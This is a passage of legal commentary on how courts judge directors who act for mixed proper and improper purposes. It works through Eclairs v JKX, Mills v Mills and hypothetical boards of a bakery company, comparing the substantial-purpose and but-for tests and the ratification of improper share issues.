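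One way to tell the difference is to ask how the directors would react if they could achieve their stated purpose without ending Ms Reed's majority. Suppose she offers to buy 51% of the new shares at the same price, so that Tarn raises just as much money and she keeps her majority. Directors who merely welcomed the loss of her majority would be disappointed but would have no reason to refuse, whereas directors who were trying to end it would have to find a reason to turn her offer down.

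David Mabb QC, counsel for Eclairs, put a question of this kind to JKX's directors about their suspension of the two investors' votes. The trial judgment in *Eclairs Group Ltd and another v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (Mann 2013) reproduces parts of the cross-examination. Mabb asked Lord Oxford, a director, whether it would have been unhelpful if the investors had then supplied the missing information. A board that mainly wanted information should have been glad to get it. Lord Oxford accepted that it would have been unhelpful in one sense, because the investors would have regained their votes and defeated the board's special resolutions.

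### Purposes that lead to other purposes

When asked about their purpose, directors often name a more distant and more respectable aim. Mabb asked Lord Oxford whether his purpose had been to stop the two investors voting. Lord Oxford said no, it had been to promote the success of the company. Mabb asked how the suspension would do that, and Lord Oxford replied that it would allow the special resolutions to pass.

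In *The Ascertainment of Purpose When Bona Fides Are in Issue* (1989), the Australian barrister David Bennett used electrical wiring to explain why it is wrong to treat such aims as alternatives. Lights wired in series are on a single path, so the current must pass through one to reach the next, while lights wired in parallel are on separate paths. A man who opens his car door to get in, and gets in to drive to a restaurant, has purposes in series. It makes no sense to ask which is the main one, because each is a step towards the next. But he may be going to the restaurant both for the food and to see a friend. Those purposes are in parallel, and he can sensibly say he cares more about one than the other.

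Most of Lord Oxford's aims were means to further aims. He wanted to stop the investors voting so that the resolutions would pass, which would let JKX raise capital and thereby succeed. A court therefore cannot usefully ask whether he wanted to stop the votes or help the company. It can ask whether he suspended the votes to pass the resolutions or to obtain information, because neither of those aims was a means to the other.

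Bennett thought that judges had often confused the two, and that *Howard Smith* added nothing useful to the law. He objected to how the Privy Council explained *Teck*, the Canadian case about the copper mine. He thought it had contrasted the directors' wish to avoid a bad contract with a wish to block a takeover, although they would avoid the contract by blocking the takeover.

This may be a fair criticism of the Privy Council's remarks about *Teck*, but it does not undermine Street's finding. The allotment at Millers both raised money and broke up a majority. Neither result was a step towards the other, so Street could sensibly ask which the directors had been pursuing. A court also does not need to weigh purposes in series to apply the rule. If directors may not use a power to remove a majority, it is no defence that they did so as a step towards something good. Bennett himself thought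 this was the more likely explanation of *Hogg v Cramphorn*.

A court can also investigate whether the directors really had the respectable aim they claimed. In *Advance Bank Australia Ltd v FAI Insurances Ltd* (1987), which Bennett describes, five of a bank's nine directors were standing for re-election against four candidates associated with a shareholder that held almost 10% of the shares. The board used the bank's money to hire a firm that telephoned shareholders and urged them to re-elect the directors. The directors said that the bank might lose its licence if one shareholder had four nominees on the board. The New South Wales Court of Appeal found that the facts did not support this defence and that the true purpose was simply re-election. It accepted that such spending could sometimes be proper. For instance, a company that ran a school could pay to warn its shareholders that a candidate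 had a criminal record.

### The seven directors of JKX

Seven directors took part in JKX's decision to suspend the votes, and Mann considered them one by one. At Mabb's request, and over the company's objection, he kept directors out of court until they had given evidence, so that they could not adjust their answers to match their colleagues'. He found all of them honest. Mabb questioned six about their purpose but ran out of time for the seventh, Richard Murray, whom Glengary's barrister cross-examined only briefly.

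| Director | Position | Purpose, according to Mann |
|---|---|---|
| Alastair Ferguson | Non-executive | To obtain the information |
| Dipesh Shah | Non-executive | Balanced: obtaining the information was important, and protecting the company was not a separate dominant aim |
| Martin Miller | Technical director | To stop the two investors voting |
| Lord Oxford | Non-executive | Mainly to pass the resolutions; the information was subsidiary |
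| Nigel Moore | Chairman | Predominantly to pass the resolutions; he also had the information in mind |
| Cynthia Dubin | Finance director | To pass the resolutions and counter the raiders |
| Richard Murray | Non-executive | No separate finding |

Miller's evidence was the clearest. He was abroad on the day of the board meeting and left his vote with the chairman, saying that he wanted to impose the restrictions "with the objective of preventing them from voting at the annual general meeting". In court he described the benefits of the suspension, chiefly that the resolutions would almost certainly pass. Mann then asked him whether those benefits were his purpose, and Miller said they were. The question mattered because a director can see a benefit in a decision without that benefit being the reason for it.

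Lord Oxford and Moore were harder to classify. Lord Oxford at first described his purpose without mentioning the information, but later said that the board had been focusing on it "very much" and that it was "extremely significant". Moore called it "part of the jigsaw". Mann accepted that the information mattered to both men but concluded from their evidence as a whole that it mattered less than the vote.

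He also looked at what the board had done before the meeting. The directors were anxious about the resolutions and had been surveying other shareholders to find out how they would vote. The formal minutes spoke in general terms about directors' duties and the company's success, and said nothing about needing the missing information. Minutes like these are weak evidence in a board's favour, because somebody writes them with later readers in mind. (Similar doubts arise about an AI model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.)

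Mann accepted innocent explanations for some of the board's conduct. Mabb argued that the directors had revealed their purpose by arranging to consider the investors' answers just before the annual meeting. Mann disagreed, because the answers might have contained something that shareholders needed to know before they voted. He also gave little weight to a message that a Mr Baines sent to the Takeover Panel, which supervises British takeovers, on the day of the board meeting. The message suggested that the board had already decided, but Mann thought Baines had presumed what the directors would decide and could not have consulted several of them.

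Street disbelieved Millers' directors and inferred their purpose from other evidence, whereas Mann largely accepted what JKX's directors said about theirs. The difference is probably due to what the directors thought they were allowed to say. Millers' lawyers had warned its board that only a need for capital would justify issuing the shares. JKX argued at trial that it could properly suspend votes to defeat a raid, so its directors had less reason to hide that purpose. The Supreme Court has since rejected that argument, so future boards will know which purpose to claim, and judges will probably have to rely more on inference, as Street did.

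### Counting purposes across a board

Mann found that four of the seven directors, Dubin, Moore, Miller and Lord Oxford, had an improper purpose. He treated the majority's purpose as the board's, so Murray's purpose made no difference. Neither side had argued the point. Mann relied on *Bell Group v Westpac* (2008), in which a Western Australian judge said it was enough that "the majority of directors were acting improperly". That judge had cited *Harlowe's Nominees*, but Mann could not find the proposition there. He adopted it anyway as a matter of common sense and principle.

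Four directors with the same improper purpose make an easy case. Suppose instead that Tarn has seven directors, who all vote to issue 200 shares to the supplier. Three want money for the second bakery. Two want to take away Ms Reed's majority. The other two want to do a favour for the supplier, who is their cousin. The result depends on how the court counts:

| Method of counting | Result for Tarn |
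|---|---|
| Take the purpose that most directors share | Three wanted money, more than wanted anything else, so the issue stands |
| Look for one purpose shared by a majority | There isn't one, so the board has no purpose to test |
| Add together all the directors with an improper purpose | Four of the seven acted improperly, so the issue falls |

The last method is the best of these. It fits the wording in *Bell Group*, where the test is whether most directors acted improperly, even if their reasons differed. It also fits section 171, which places the duty on each director. All four directors broke that duty. Under the first method, the share issue could survive because they broke it in two different ways, which would be an odd reason to uphold it.

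Even so, a majority of the board is only a rough guide. The judge in *Bell Group* explained the requirement on the basis that the directors' impropriety must cause the breach. Suppose Tarn's board approves the issue by four votes to three, and only one of the four supporters has an improper purpose. Six directors have done nothing wrong, but the issue would have failed if the seventh had voted against it. A court that looked at causation might therefore set the issue aside, while one that counted directors would not.

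Counting the directors' purposes also misses a director who misleads the others. If Tarn's chairman wants to remove Ms Reed's majority and falsely tells his six colleagues that the bakery will run out of cash by Friday, they may all vote for the share issue to raise money. The board's purpose is then proper by six to one, although the issue happened only because of the chairman's plan. A claimant would do better to rely on the chairman's disloyalty under section 172, as Saxon Woods did against Costa.

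Finally, a court must assign a purpose to each director before it can count them. That was easy enough with Miller, but Moore wanted both the resolutions and the information, so Mann had to decide which purpose predominated before he could add Moore to the majority.

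## Mixed purposes: the substantial-purpose and but-for tests

Mr Justice Mann asked which of the mixed purposes of JKX's chairman, Nigel Moore, predominated. He could instead have asked whether Moore would have voted to suspend the two investors' shares even if he had cared nothing for the resolutions. The two questions can lead to opposite conclusions, because someone may care most about one reason for a decision when another reason would have been enough. The UK Supreme Court discussed both questions in *Eclairs* in 2015 but did not decide which matters.

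### Four possible tests

If a board had both proper and improper purposes, a court could apply any of four tests. Under each, a decision "falls" if the court can set it aside.

- Under the strict test, a decision falls if the directors had any improper purpose, however minor.
- Under the substantial-purpose test, a decision falls if its main purpose was improper.
- Under the but-for test, a decision falls if the directors would not have made it without their improper purposes.
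- Under the two-pronged test, a decision falls if either the substantial-purpose test or the but-for test condemns it. Eclairs and Glengary, the two investors, suggested this test to Mann at the trial in 2013.

Courts use something close to the strict test when they review government decisions. Lord Sumption noted in *Eclairs* that a court will generally set such a decision aside if an irrelevant consideration materially influenced it, even if relevant considerations mattered more. Courts can apply an equally strict test in equity, for example when someone obtains a contract by deceit. But Lord Sumption said that company law had developed differently, and a court will set aside a board's decision only if its primary or dominant purpose was improper. He thought there might be an exception for directors influenced by dishonesty or personal interest.

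### Five boards at Tarn

Suppose the friendly supplier offers Tarn, the bakery company, cash for 200 new shares. The board accepts, and Ms Reed loses her majority. As before, raising money is a proper purpose and ending her majority is an improper one. The table compares five boards that accept the offer for different reasons.

| Tarn's board | Strict | Substantial-purpose | But-for | Two-pronged |
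|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mainly wanted to end Ms Reed's majority, and would otherwise have refused the offer | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| B. Mainly wanted to end her majority, but needed the money badly enough to accept anyway | Falls | Falls | Stands | Falls |
| C. Mainly wanted the money, but accepted a low price only because the issue would also end her majority | Falls | Stands | Falls | Falls |
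| D. Mainly wanted the money and would have accepted anyway; ending her majority was a minor extra reason | Falls | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| E. Wanted to end her majority and to do the supplier a favour; either reason was enough, but the money was not | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

All five boards fail the strict test. Board D fails it even though Ms Reed would still have lost her majority if its directors had thought only about money. The substantial-purpose and but-for tests give the same results for Boards A, D and E, so a judge can usually decide a case without choosing between them.

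The two tests give different results for Boards B and C. Board B has to pay for the new bakery by Friday, the bank has refused a loan, and only the supplier has offered to invest. The directors talk about little except getting rid of Ms Reed, but they would have taken the money whoever held the majority. Board C talks mostly about the bakery. It would narrowly have turned down the supplier's price on the figures alone, but it accepts because of the prospect of ending Ms Reed's majority.

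Board E shows why a court applying the but-for test has to remove all the improper purposes together. Its directors wanted to end Ms Reed's majority and to do the supplier a favour, and either purpose alone would have led them to issue the shares. A judge who removed one purpose at a time would find that neither made a difference, and would uphold a share issue that had no adequate proper reason behind it. Lord Sumption's wording avoids this, because he asked what the directors would have done without the "improper purpose(s)".

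### A family quarrel over a sheep station

The substantial-purpose and but-for tests both draw on Mr Justice Dixon's judgment in *Mills v Mills* (1938), a decision of the High Court of Australia. The case concerned a family company, incorporated in New South Wales, that bred stud sheep. Neilson Mills had run it very successfully for many years, and the articles made him managing director for life. His nephew Ainslie joined the board in 1935 and began to challenge his control. The only other director was the company secretary, Samuel Birtchnell, who owned no shares and generally supported Neilson.

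The company had 34,500 ordinary shares with one vote each and 11,500 preference shares with three votes each, so the two classes had equal voting power. Neilson held mainly ordinary shares and Ainslie mainly preference shares. Neilson also controlled the votes of two family trusts whose beneficiaries tended to favour Ainslie. On 28 August 1936, under pressure, he agreed to retire as trustee of the trusts.

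Ten days later, before he had retired, he and Birtchnell outvoted Ainslie at a board meeting. They turned £86,250 of the company's accumulated profits into 86,250 new ordinary shares and gave them to the ordinary shareholders, five for every two they already held. The preference shareholders received none. Neilson usually had the support of his sister Winifred, and he was still trustee of his son's shares. Their holdings and his own together rose from about 43% of the votes to about 52%, so Neilson could expect to win an ordinary resolution even if both trusts opposed him.

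Neilson gave a different reason. He feared that the quarrel with Ainslie might end in a liquidation, in which the preference shareholders would share the company's assets equally with the ordinary shareholders. He thought this unfair, because the accumulated profits belonged to the ordinary shareholders and would have gone to them if the company had paid larger dividends.

The trial judge, Mr Justice Lowe, accepted that the two directors' main reason for the resolution was that they thought it was in the company's best interests. He also found that they had known how it would affect the voting, and that Neilson "probably hoped" it would make a majority easier to obtain. All five judges of the High Court dismissed Ainslie's appeal.

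Ainslie's barrister had argued for something like the strict test, saying that a court could not uphold the use of a power once a director had thought of his own advantage. Chief Justice Latham replied that this would paralyse the management of companies, and that the law did not require directors to live in "an unreal region of detached altruism". He said that most companies want their directors to own shares, and many require it, so a director who helps the company usually helps himself as well.

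### Dixon's two sentences

Dixon rejected the strict test for a more practical reason. Once the law makes the validity of a decision depend on people's purposes, he said, it opens up "an almost infinite analysis of the fears and desires" that move them. A court could not examine a board's resolutions that way, so it had to look for the substantial object that "formed the real ground of the board's action". If that object was within the scope of the power, the directors had used it validly.

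This is the substantial-purpose test, but his next sentence gives the but-for test. He said that the directors' act would be void if "except for some ulterior and illegitimate object, the power would not have been exercised", even if the directors had incidentally achieved something within the purpose of the power.

The two sentences seem to lead to opposite results for Board C. Its main object was to raise money, which suggests that the share issue is valid, but it would not have issued the shares without an illegitimate object, which suggests that the issue is void. One way to reconcile the sentences is to read the "real ground" of a decision as whatever the directors would not have acted without. Another is to stress the word "incidentally", since Dixon may have been thinking of a board like Board A, for which any benefit to the business is a by-product, and not of directors who cared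 more about the business than about the votes.

He did not have to choose, because he did not think that the voting had motivated the resolution at all. As he read Lowe's findings, Neilson had foreseen and hoped that the new shares would strengthen his position, but this was not one of his reasons for issuing them. On that reading, the resolution is valid even under the strict test.

Mr Justice Rich, with whom Mr Justice Evatt agreed, also used but-for language, but applied it to the proper purpose. He thought Lowe had meant that the directors would never have passed the resolution except to give the ordinary shareholders a title to the profits, and that this was enough to make it valid. This reasoning would be unreliable where purposes are truly mixed. Board C would not have issued shares without wanting the money either. A decision can depend on both a proper and an improper reason, so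 showing that the proper one was necessary does not show that the improper one was unnecessary.

### Removing a purpose without removing the facts

Lowe had "no doubt whatever" that Neilson's retirement from the trusts explained the form and timing of the resolution. This finding looked helpful to Ainslie, whose barrister argued in the High Court that the directors would therefore not have passed the resolution but for the wish to alter the voting.

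Dixon thought the finding could have an innocent meaning. Neilson and Birtchnell had already provisionally decided to distribute the profits in cash, but had run into difficulties, such as having to sell land to raise the money. Neilson was about to lose control of the trusts' votes. It was natural for him to make sure that the ordinary shareholders got their profits while he still could, and by then the company could distribute the profits only as new shares.

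If Dixon was right, the directors would not have passed the resolution on 7 September unless Neilson had been about to lose votes, but that does not make the resolution improper. A court applying the but-for test imagines the directors without a particular purpose but in the same situation. A loss of votes can lead a director to act for a proper purpose or an improper one.

Timing can still matter, as it did in *Howard Smith*, because the test is whether the board would have made the same decision at the time. Board B could not save its share issue by showing that it would probably have issued some shares to somebody within the next few years.

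### A founder's succession plan

In *Whitehouse v Carlton Hotel* (1987), which Lord Sumption cited as *Whitehouse v Carlton House Pty*, the High Court of Australia struck down a share issue made by a company's governing director. The articles gave the directors' powers to him alone, and he had issued the shares to settle who would control the company after his death.

Three of the five judges, Justices Mason, Deane and Dawson, said it would seem preferable "as a matter of logic and principle" to ask whether the improper purpose was causative. Under this test, a share issue is invalid if the director would not have used the power without the improper purpose, whether that purpose was dominant or only one of several significant causes. Dixon left the question about Board C open, but under this test its share issue would be invalid.

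It does not answer the question about Board B. The three judges said that a share issue is set aside *if* the improper purpose made the difference, but not *only if* it did, so their words allow a court to set aside a decision whose main purpose was improper even though the board would have made it anyway. The governing director also seems to have had one overriding purpose, control after his death, so the remark about several causes may not have affected the result.

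*Howard Smith* does not settle the matter either. The trial judge found that the board's primary purpose was to end a majority, and on Lord Sumption's account the directors would not have issued the shares without that purpose. Like Board A's decision, the share issue would therefore have been improper under either test.

### Lord Sumption's argument for the but-for test

Lord Sumption, with whom Lord Hodge agreed, tried to derive the but-for test from the directors' duty itself. His argument in *Eclairs* has six steps:

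1. Section 171(b) of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to use their powers "only" for proper purposes. They break this duty if they let any improper purpose influence them.
2. Courts nevertheless uphold some decisions that an improper purpose influenced.
3. The explanation cannot be that equity condones minor improper purposes and condemns major ones. It must be that the law distinguishes between some consequences of a breach of duty and others.
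4. The only rational basis for that distinction is that some breaches may cause no injustice to the interests that equity protects.
5. Whether a breach caused an injustice is a question of causation, so a court has to ask which considerations led the directors to act as they did.
6. If they would not have made the decision without the improper purpose, it would be irrational to uphold it just because they also had proper reasons, even weightier ones. If they would have made the same decision for proper reasons alone, it is hard to see why justice requires a court to set it aside.

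Lord Sumption in effect used something like the strict test to decide whether directors had broken their duty, and the but-for test to decide whether their decision could stand. On this view, the directors on all five of Tarn's boards have broken section 171(b), at least if Board D's minor reason had some influence on its decision. But the share issue is invalid only for Boards A, C and E.

He also had practical objections to looking for the "weightiest" purpose, the one the directors felt most strongly about. A director with several reasons that all point the same way has no need to rank them when he decides, and any ranking he produces during a lawsuit is likely to be "artificial and defensive". The ranking may also mislead, because the consequence that pleases a director most is not necessarily his purpose. Identifying the weightiest purpose is harder still for a board of seven.

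The argument is convincing about Board C. Ms Reed lost her majority because the directors wanted to take it away. It should not matter to her, or to a court protecting the shareholders' right to choose the board, that the directors cared even more about the bakery.

It is less convincing about Board B, because the fourth step is open to doubt. Courts might uphold decisions with minor improper purposes for the reason Dixon gave, that they cannot trace every hope and fear in a boardroom. That reason would justify ignoring Board D's passing thought about Ms Reed, but not Board B's main purpose. A court might also want to deter directors from using their powers in this way, as Lord Justice Briggs did when *Eclairs* was in the Court of Appeal. But if a court sets aside Board B's share issue, the directors could presumably issue the same shares again the next day, thinking only about the money.

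### Lord Mance's reservations

Lord Mance, with whom Lord Neuberger agreed, had some sympathy with the but-for test. He accepted that it was a single, simple test and might even be preferable to looking for the principal purpose. But he did not think the court should adopt it in *Eclairs*, and gave four reasons.

He was not sure what "only" means in section 171(b). On its face, he said, the word requires all the directors' purposes to be legitimate. But he quoted the textbook *Buckley on the Companies Act*, which reads the section as requiring directors to act "primarily (or substantially) only" for proper purposes. *Buckley* reads it this way because the older law upheld a decision if its primary purpose was proper, and section 170(4) ties the new duty to that law. On *Buckley*'s reading, the directors of Board D have not broken their duty, so the first step of Lord Sumption's argument fails.

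Langford and Ramsay give some support to *Buckley*, noting that, according to the Act's background documents, the word "only" was not meant to be significant. The group that reviewed company law before the Act had left the details of the duty to the courts. "Primarily only" is still an awkward phrase, and a reader of section 171(b) would not guess that it permits a secondary improper purpose.

Lord Mance also had reservations about the earlier cases. He did not think Lord Wilberforce's phrase "substantial or primary", in *Howard Smith*, necessarily meant the purpose that caused the decision. He found Dixon's judgment "far from conclusive". He also thought *Whitehouse* might support the two-pronged test, since it could mean that a court may set a decision aside on but-for grounds "even where the principal purpose was legitimate". His caution seems right, because *Howard Smith* and *Whitehouse*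 both seem to concern boards like Board A, and *Mills* a board with no improper purpose at all.

The trust cases are also difficult to apply to directors. Lord Sumption said that the but-for test matched the approach courts had always taken to trustees' powers of appointment (powers to choose who receives trust property), and cited decisions going back to 1858. But Dixon had said that the rule for directors could not be as exact as the rule for trustees. Lord Mance pointed to that passage when he questioned whether section 171(b) holds directors to the same standard as trustees.

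He also doubted that the but-for test was any easier to apply. Directors can be just as artificial and defensive in saying what they would have done as in saying what mattered most to them. Their exchanges at the time may show their main purpose, but are much less likely to show what they would have done without it, unless a lawyer had prompted them to discuss it.

This is a good answer to Lord Sumption's practical objections, though it does not show that the substantial-purpose test is always easier. For Board B, a judge could learn a good deal from the bank's refusal and the payment due on Friday, without knowing how strongly anyone felt about Ms Reed. For Board C, the judge would have to work out whether the directors would have accepted a slightly unattractive price, a question they may never have asked themselves. Nobody can rerun the board meeting without the improper purpose, but it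 might be possible to rerun an AI system's decision that way.

His last reservation was about the standard of proof.

### Who has to prove what

In *Mills*, Chief Justice Latham said that the claimant had to prove that the directors had acted from an improper motive, or arbitrarily and capriciously. Lord Mance said that, under a but-for test, the directors would presumably have to prove that the decision would have been the same. These statements are compatible, because the claimant could have to prove that the directors had an improper purpose, and the directors could then have to prove that it made no difference. But Dixon's wording and the majority's in *Whitehouse* might also mean that the claimant has to prove both that the directors had an improper purpose and that it made a difference.

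Lord Mance asked whether it would be enough for the directors to show that they would probably have made the same decision, or whether they would have to show that it was inevitable. He drew an analogy with the public law test, as Lord Justice May had stated it in 2006.

The choice could decide the case of Board B. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the board would have accepted the supplier's offer even if it had not wanted to end Ms Reed's majority. The share issue stands if the directors need to show only that this was probable, and falls if they need to show that it was inevitable. If the judge thinks the chances are exactly even, whoever has the burden of proof loses.

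Putting the burden on the directors seems fair, because they know more than Ms Reed about the company's finances and their own discussions. There is also a case for a high standard, because by that stage the court has found that they acted partly for an improper purpose, and they are asking it to uphold the decision on the basis of a hypothetical. If they had to show that the same decision was inevitable, the but-for test would rarely save a board whose main purpose was improper, and in practice it would come close to the two-pronged test.

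### Where *Eclairs* fits

*Eclairs* comes closest to the case of Board B. Mann found that the majority's main purpose in suspending the two investors' votes was improper. During closing speeches, he himself raised the possibility that the directors might have imposed the same restrictions even if they had thought only about the failure to supply information. He considered this "likely, and to be frank virtually inevitable". On those findings, the suspension would be invalid under the substantial-purpose and two-pronged tests, but probably valid under the but-for test.

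But JKX had never argued the point. The directors had not said in evidence what they would have done otherwise, and the investors' barristers had not had a fair chance to question them about it, for example by asking more about the events that led up to the disclosure notices. Mann therefore refused to let the company rely on the point, and JKX did not appeal against his refusal. Lord Sumption concluded that the hypothetical findings were not properly before the Supreme Court, so he could favour the but-for test and still decide against the company.

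He would also have resisted describing *Eclairs* as the table describes Board B. He imagined directors who suspend the votes both because the investors have withheld information and in order to pass the resolutions, but who would have done the same if they had never thought of the resolutions. He said it would then be difficult to call the resolutions a "primary consideration". They would be only a welcome consequence. On this approach, Board B cannot exist as the table describes it, because a purpose that made no difference to the decision was not the main one.

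This changes what "main" means while making the but-for test look like a way of applying the substantial-purpose test. In ordinary speech, if directors spend a whole meeting planning how to defeat Ms Reed, defeating her is their main purpose, even if an unpaid bill would have led them to the same decision. A court could adopt Lord Sumption's meaning, but it would then be changing the test as well as explaining it.

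*Eclairs* is also hard to treat as a case like Board B because a court can consider only the purposes that the directors actually had, and Board B did want the money. Mann asked what JKX's directors would have done if someone had told them that their purpose was improper and they had then considered a legitimate one. For a director such as Martin Miller, who said that he wanted to stop the investors voting, this may mean supplying a purpose that he did not have when he voted. Lord Sumption read Mann's findings as meaning that, once the majority turned to the restrictions, they were interested only in the effect on the general meeting. If so, they had no proper purpose that could have saved the decision.

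The difference matters because almost any board could say that it would have found a proper reason if its lawyers had asked for one. A but-for test that allowed this defence would protect directors who had given no thought to the purpose of their power. Lord Sumption insisted on looking at the directors' actual purposes, which rules out the defence, at least where the only purpose that influenced the board was improper.

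### The withdrawn draft

The Supreme Court heard *Eclairs* over two days in May 2015, and nobody presented arguments on causation. The judges then produced a draft judgment that adopted the but-for analysis, and Lord Mance had agreed to it. After the parties made representations, the court withdrew the draft and invited written submissions.

The investors had won the trial on the substantial-purpose test and wanted the court to restore that result. Eclairs said that the judges should leave the but-for test until a case depended on it. Both investors gave the court their 2013 submissions to Mann, in which they had proposed the two-pronged test.

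If the court adopted the but-for test, JKX might win because of Mann's "virtually inevitable" remark. JKX called the analysis a "new development in the law" and argued that the court should dismiss the investors' appeals or hold a further hearing about causation. The draft had therefore created a possible defence that JKX had not run at trial and that the investors had not had a chance to answer.

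Lord Mance thought the court should not express a firm view on a point it did not need to decide and nobody had argued orally. Lord Sumption kept the analysis in his judgment, noting that the court had received "full and helpful written submissions" after the hearing. Lord Clarke was inclined to agree with Lord Sumption but preferred to wait for full argument. Two of the five justices therefore endorsed the but-for test, one leaned towards it and two reserved their position. All five agreed that the suspension was invalid.

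### What commentators made of it

Boadle's *Improper purposes in company law* lists three questions about mixed purposes that *Eclairs* raised but did not decide: whether any improper purpose makes a decision voidable under section 171(b), how to identify the substantial purpose among several, and whether English law should adopt a but-for test. Boadle suggests that the but-for test might help identify an improper use of power. Lord Sumption would instead apply it after finding a breach of duty, to decide whether the decision stands.

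Tjio suggests that there may be a but-for requirement, which would protect directors who would have reached the same conclusion had they acted properly. Langford and Ramsay also see the but-for test as giving directors more autonomy, because an improper purpose invalidates a decision only if it caused the decision. However, which test is more favourable to directors depends on the facts. Both comments fit Board B, whose decision the but-for test upholds, but not Board C, whose share issue passes the substantial-purpose test and fails the but-for test.

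Langford and Ramsay think the difference between the tests is smaller than it looks, because even under the but-for test an improper purpose has to be a significant contributing cause. This would rule out a challenge based on a trivial purpose that tipped a very close decision. But a purpose can be significant without being the main one, as it was for Board C, so the tests would still give different results in some cases.

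They also describe a stricter requirement for claimants, which some Australian courts adopted in the 1990s by combining the two tests. In cases such as *Permanent Building Society v Wheeler* (1994), the claimant had to show both that the substantial purpose was improper and that the director would not have used the power without that purpose. Under the two-pronged test, either point is enough. A court applying the stricter requirement would uphold the share issues of Boards B, C and D, and set aside only those of Boards A and E.

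I think the two-pronged test is the best of these. It deals with Board C, where an improper purpose has deprived Ms Reed of her majority, and it does not excuse Board B on the basis of a prediction about what its directors would have done. It is harsh on Board B if the need for money was overwhelming. A court could soften this by upholding the share issue when the directors prove that they would inevitably have made it anyway for a proper purpose they actually had.

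### The position after *Eclairs*

The Supreme Court did not replace the substantial-purpose test, so *Howard Smith* remains the leading authority. The more recent share-issue cases from the British Virgin Islands and Singapore do not settle the disagreement. The finding about the board's real purpose in *Nam Tai* is consistent with both tests if the board would not have acted without that purpose. The Matex ruling covers which purposes are proper, but not how to weigh them when a board has several.

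Until a court decides a case like Board B's or Board C's, the parties have reason to prepare for both tests. A shareholder can allege both that the improper purpose was the main one and that the board would not have acted without it. Directors who want to argue that they would have made the same decision anyway should raise this before the trial and give evidence about it, which JKX's directors did not do.

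## What happens to a decision made for an improper purpose

Suppose a court finds that the directors of Tarn, the bakery company, issued 200 shares to the friendly supplier to end Ms Reed's majority. The finding doesn't by itself cancel the new shares. The court may set the issue aside, but it might not if the other shareholders have approved it or if the shares are now held by someone who knew nothing of the directors' purpose.

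### Void and voidable

A void act has no legal effect from the start. If the issue of shares at Tarn were void, the supplier would never have become a shareholder, and anyone who bought the shares from him would have bought nothing. A voidable act is effective until someone entitled to challenge it has it set aside. If the issue is voidable and nobody challenges it, the supplier keeps his shares and his votes.

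An allotment made for an improper purpose is voidable because, as the Privy Council explained in *Tianrui* (2024), the limit on directors' purposes comes from equity. An excess of power is a more basic defect, because the directors never had the power they claimed to use.

Judges have not always chosen their words so carefully. In *Piercy v S Mills & Co* (1920), a manager had bought a majority of the company's shares and wanted to make himself and his two brothers directors. The board twice allotted shares to its friends to destroy his majority, and the judge declared the allotments "invalid and void". Mr Justice Dixon also used the word "void" in *Mills v Mills*. The word made no practical difference in either case, since the shares in *Piercy* had gone to the directors' friends and the allotment in *Mills* was upheld. Chief Justice King was more precise in *Residues Treatment & Trading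 Co Ltd v Southern Resources Ltd* (1988), a South Australian case, where he said that an improper allotment is valid until the company disavows it in general meeting or a court declares it invalid.

If Ms Reed succeeds, the court can order Tarn to remove the supplier's 200 shares from its register, as the trial judge did with the new shares in *Howard Smith*. She will then hold 51% again. Tarn will normally have to repay the supplier, even if it has already spent his money on ovens.

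### Asking the shareholders afterwards

In *Hogg v Cramphorn*, Mr Justice Buckley found that the directors had issued shares for an improper purpose but did not set the issue aside immediately. He reasoned that a majority of the shareholders could have approved the issue beforehand, and then nobody could have said that the directors were overriding the majority. He therefore adjourned the case so that a general meeting could consider the share issue. The holders of the disputed shares undertook not to vote them, and the meeting approved the issue.

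The approved shares still had only the same voting rights as the others, because Buckley had also held that the articles gave the directors no power to issue shares with ten votes each. A simple majority of shareholders could forgive an abuse of power, but giving the board a power it lacked under the articles would have meant changing the articles, which requires a special resolution.

In *Bamford v Bamford* (1970), the Court of Appeal approved Buckley's approach. Directors had allotted a large block of shares to obstruct a takeover, and two minority shareholders sued. The board called a general meeting to ratify the allotment, and the resolution passed by a substantial majority without the votes of the new shares. The courts assumed that the directors' purpose had been improper and asked whether the shareholders could still approve the allotment.

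Mr Justice Plowman held that they could, relying on a residual power of the general meeting. The Court of Appeal agreed with the result but gave a simpler reason. An improper motive made the allotment voidable but left it within the directors' powers. Lord Justice Harman thought the case "tolerably plain", since the company in general meeting could undo the allotment and so could also decide to keep it. On this view, a company that ratifies the directors' decision gives up its right to reverse it, rather than making the decision again.

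The result of a ratification vote can depend on who is allowed to vote. At Tarn, the other original shareholders have 490 votes against Ms Reed's 510, so even if they all supported the board, it would lose without the supplier. With the supplier's 200 votes, which are the ones she is challenging, the board would win by 690 to 510. Ratification is therefore little use to a board that has diluted a determined majority, but it can save the decision of a board whose shareholders agree with it. The directors in *Hogg* and *Bamford* had feared that most shareholders would accept an unwelcome bid, but in both companies the majority supported the board when asked.

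When shareholders vote to ratify a director's breach of duty, section 239 of the Companies Act 2006 requires the company to disregard votes in favour from that director and from shareholders connected with him. Walker Morris' law firm note *Ratification of a director's breach of duty* (2015) reports a High Court ruling that a sole director who is also the sole shareholder cannot ratify his own wrongdoing, even informally.

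### When a majority may not ratify

A majority that has no personal interest in the new shares can still misuse a vote to ratify their issue. Suppose Ms Reed had owned only 300 of Tarn's 1,000 shares, enough to block a special resolution. After the issue of 200 shares to the supplier, she would have exactly 25%, just too little to block one. The holders of the other 700 shares would have enough votes to ratify the issue. But if they did so to remove her veto, they would be furthering the directors' improper purpose.

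The Privy Council said in *Tianrui* that shareholders acting unanimously can ratify anything the directors of a solvent company do within the company's own capacity, but equity does not allow a majority to use its votes to oppress the minority. If the directors' improper purpose was to help an existing majority oppress the minority, that majority can hardly cure the breach by voting to ratify it. In *Hogg* and *Bamford*, by contrast, no court found that the ratification had oppressed anyone.

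### A lost veto in *Tianrui*

*Tianrui* came from the Cayman Islands and concerned China Shanshui Cement, a company listed in Hong Kong. Tianrui, a competitor, owned 28.16% of the company. Two other competitors, Asia Cement and China National Building Materials, owned 26.72% and 16.67%, and an investment company owned 25.09%. Together the four held over 96%. The stock exchange had warned that it would delist the company unless it met certain conditions, including having at least 25% of its shares in public hands by 31 October 2018.

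In May 2018 the other three large shareholders voted to replace the board. In August and September the new board raised about US$532 million by issuing convertible bonds, which the holders could exchange for shares at HK$6.29 each. In October it offered a price of HK$4.20 for early conversion, which gave bondholders about 50% more shares for the same money. A general meeting approved the new shares on 30 October, and trading resumed the next day. Tianrui's holding had fallen to 21.85%, and it had lost its veto.

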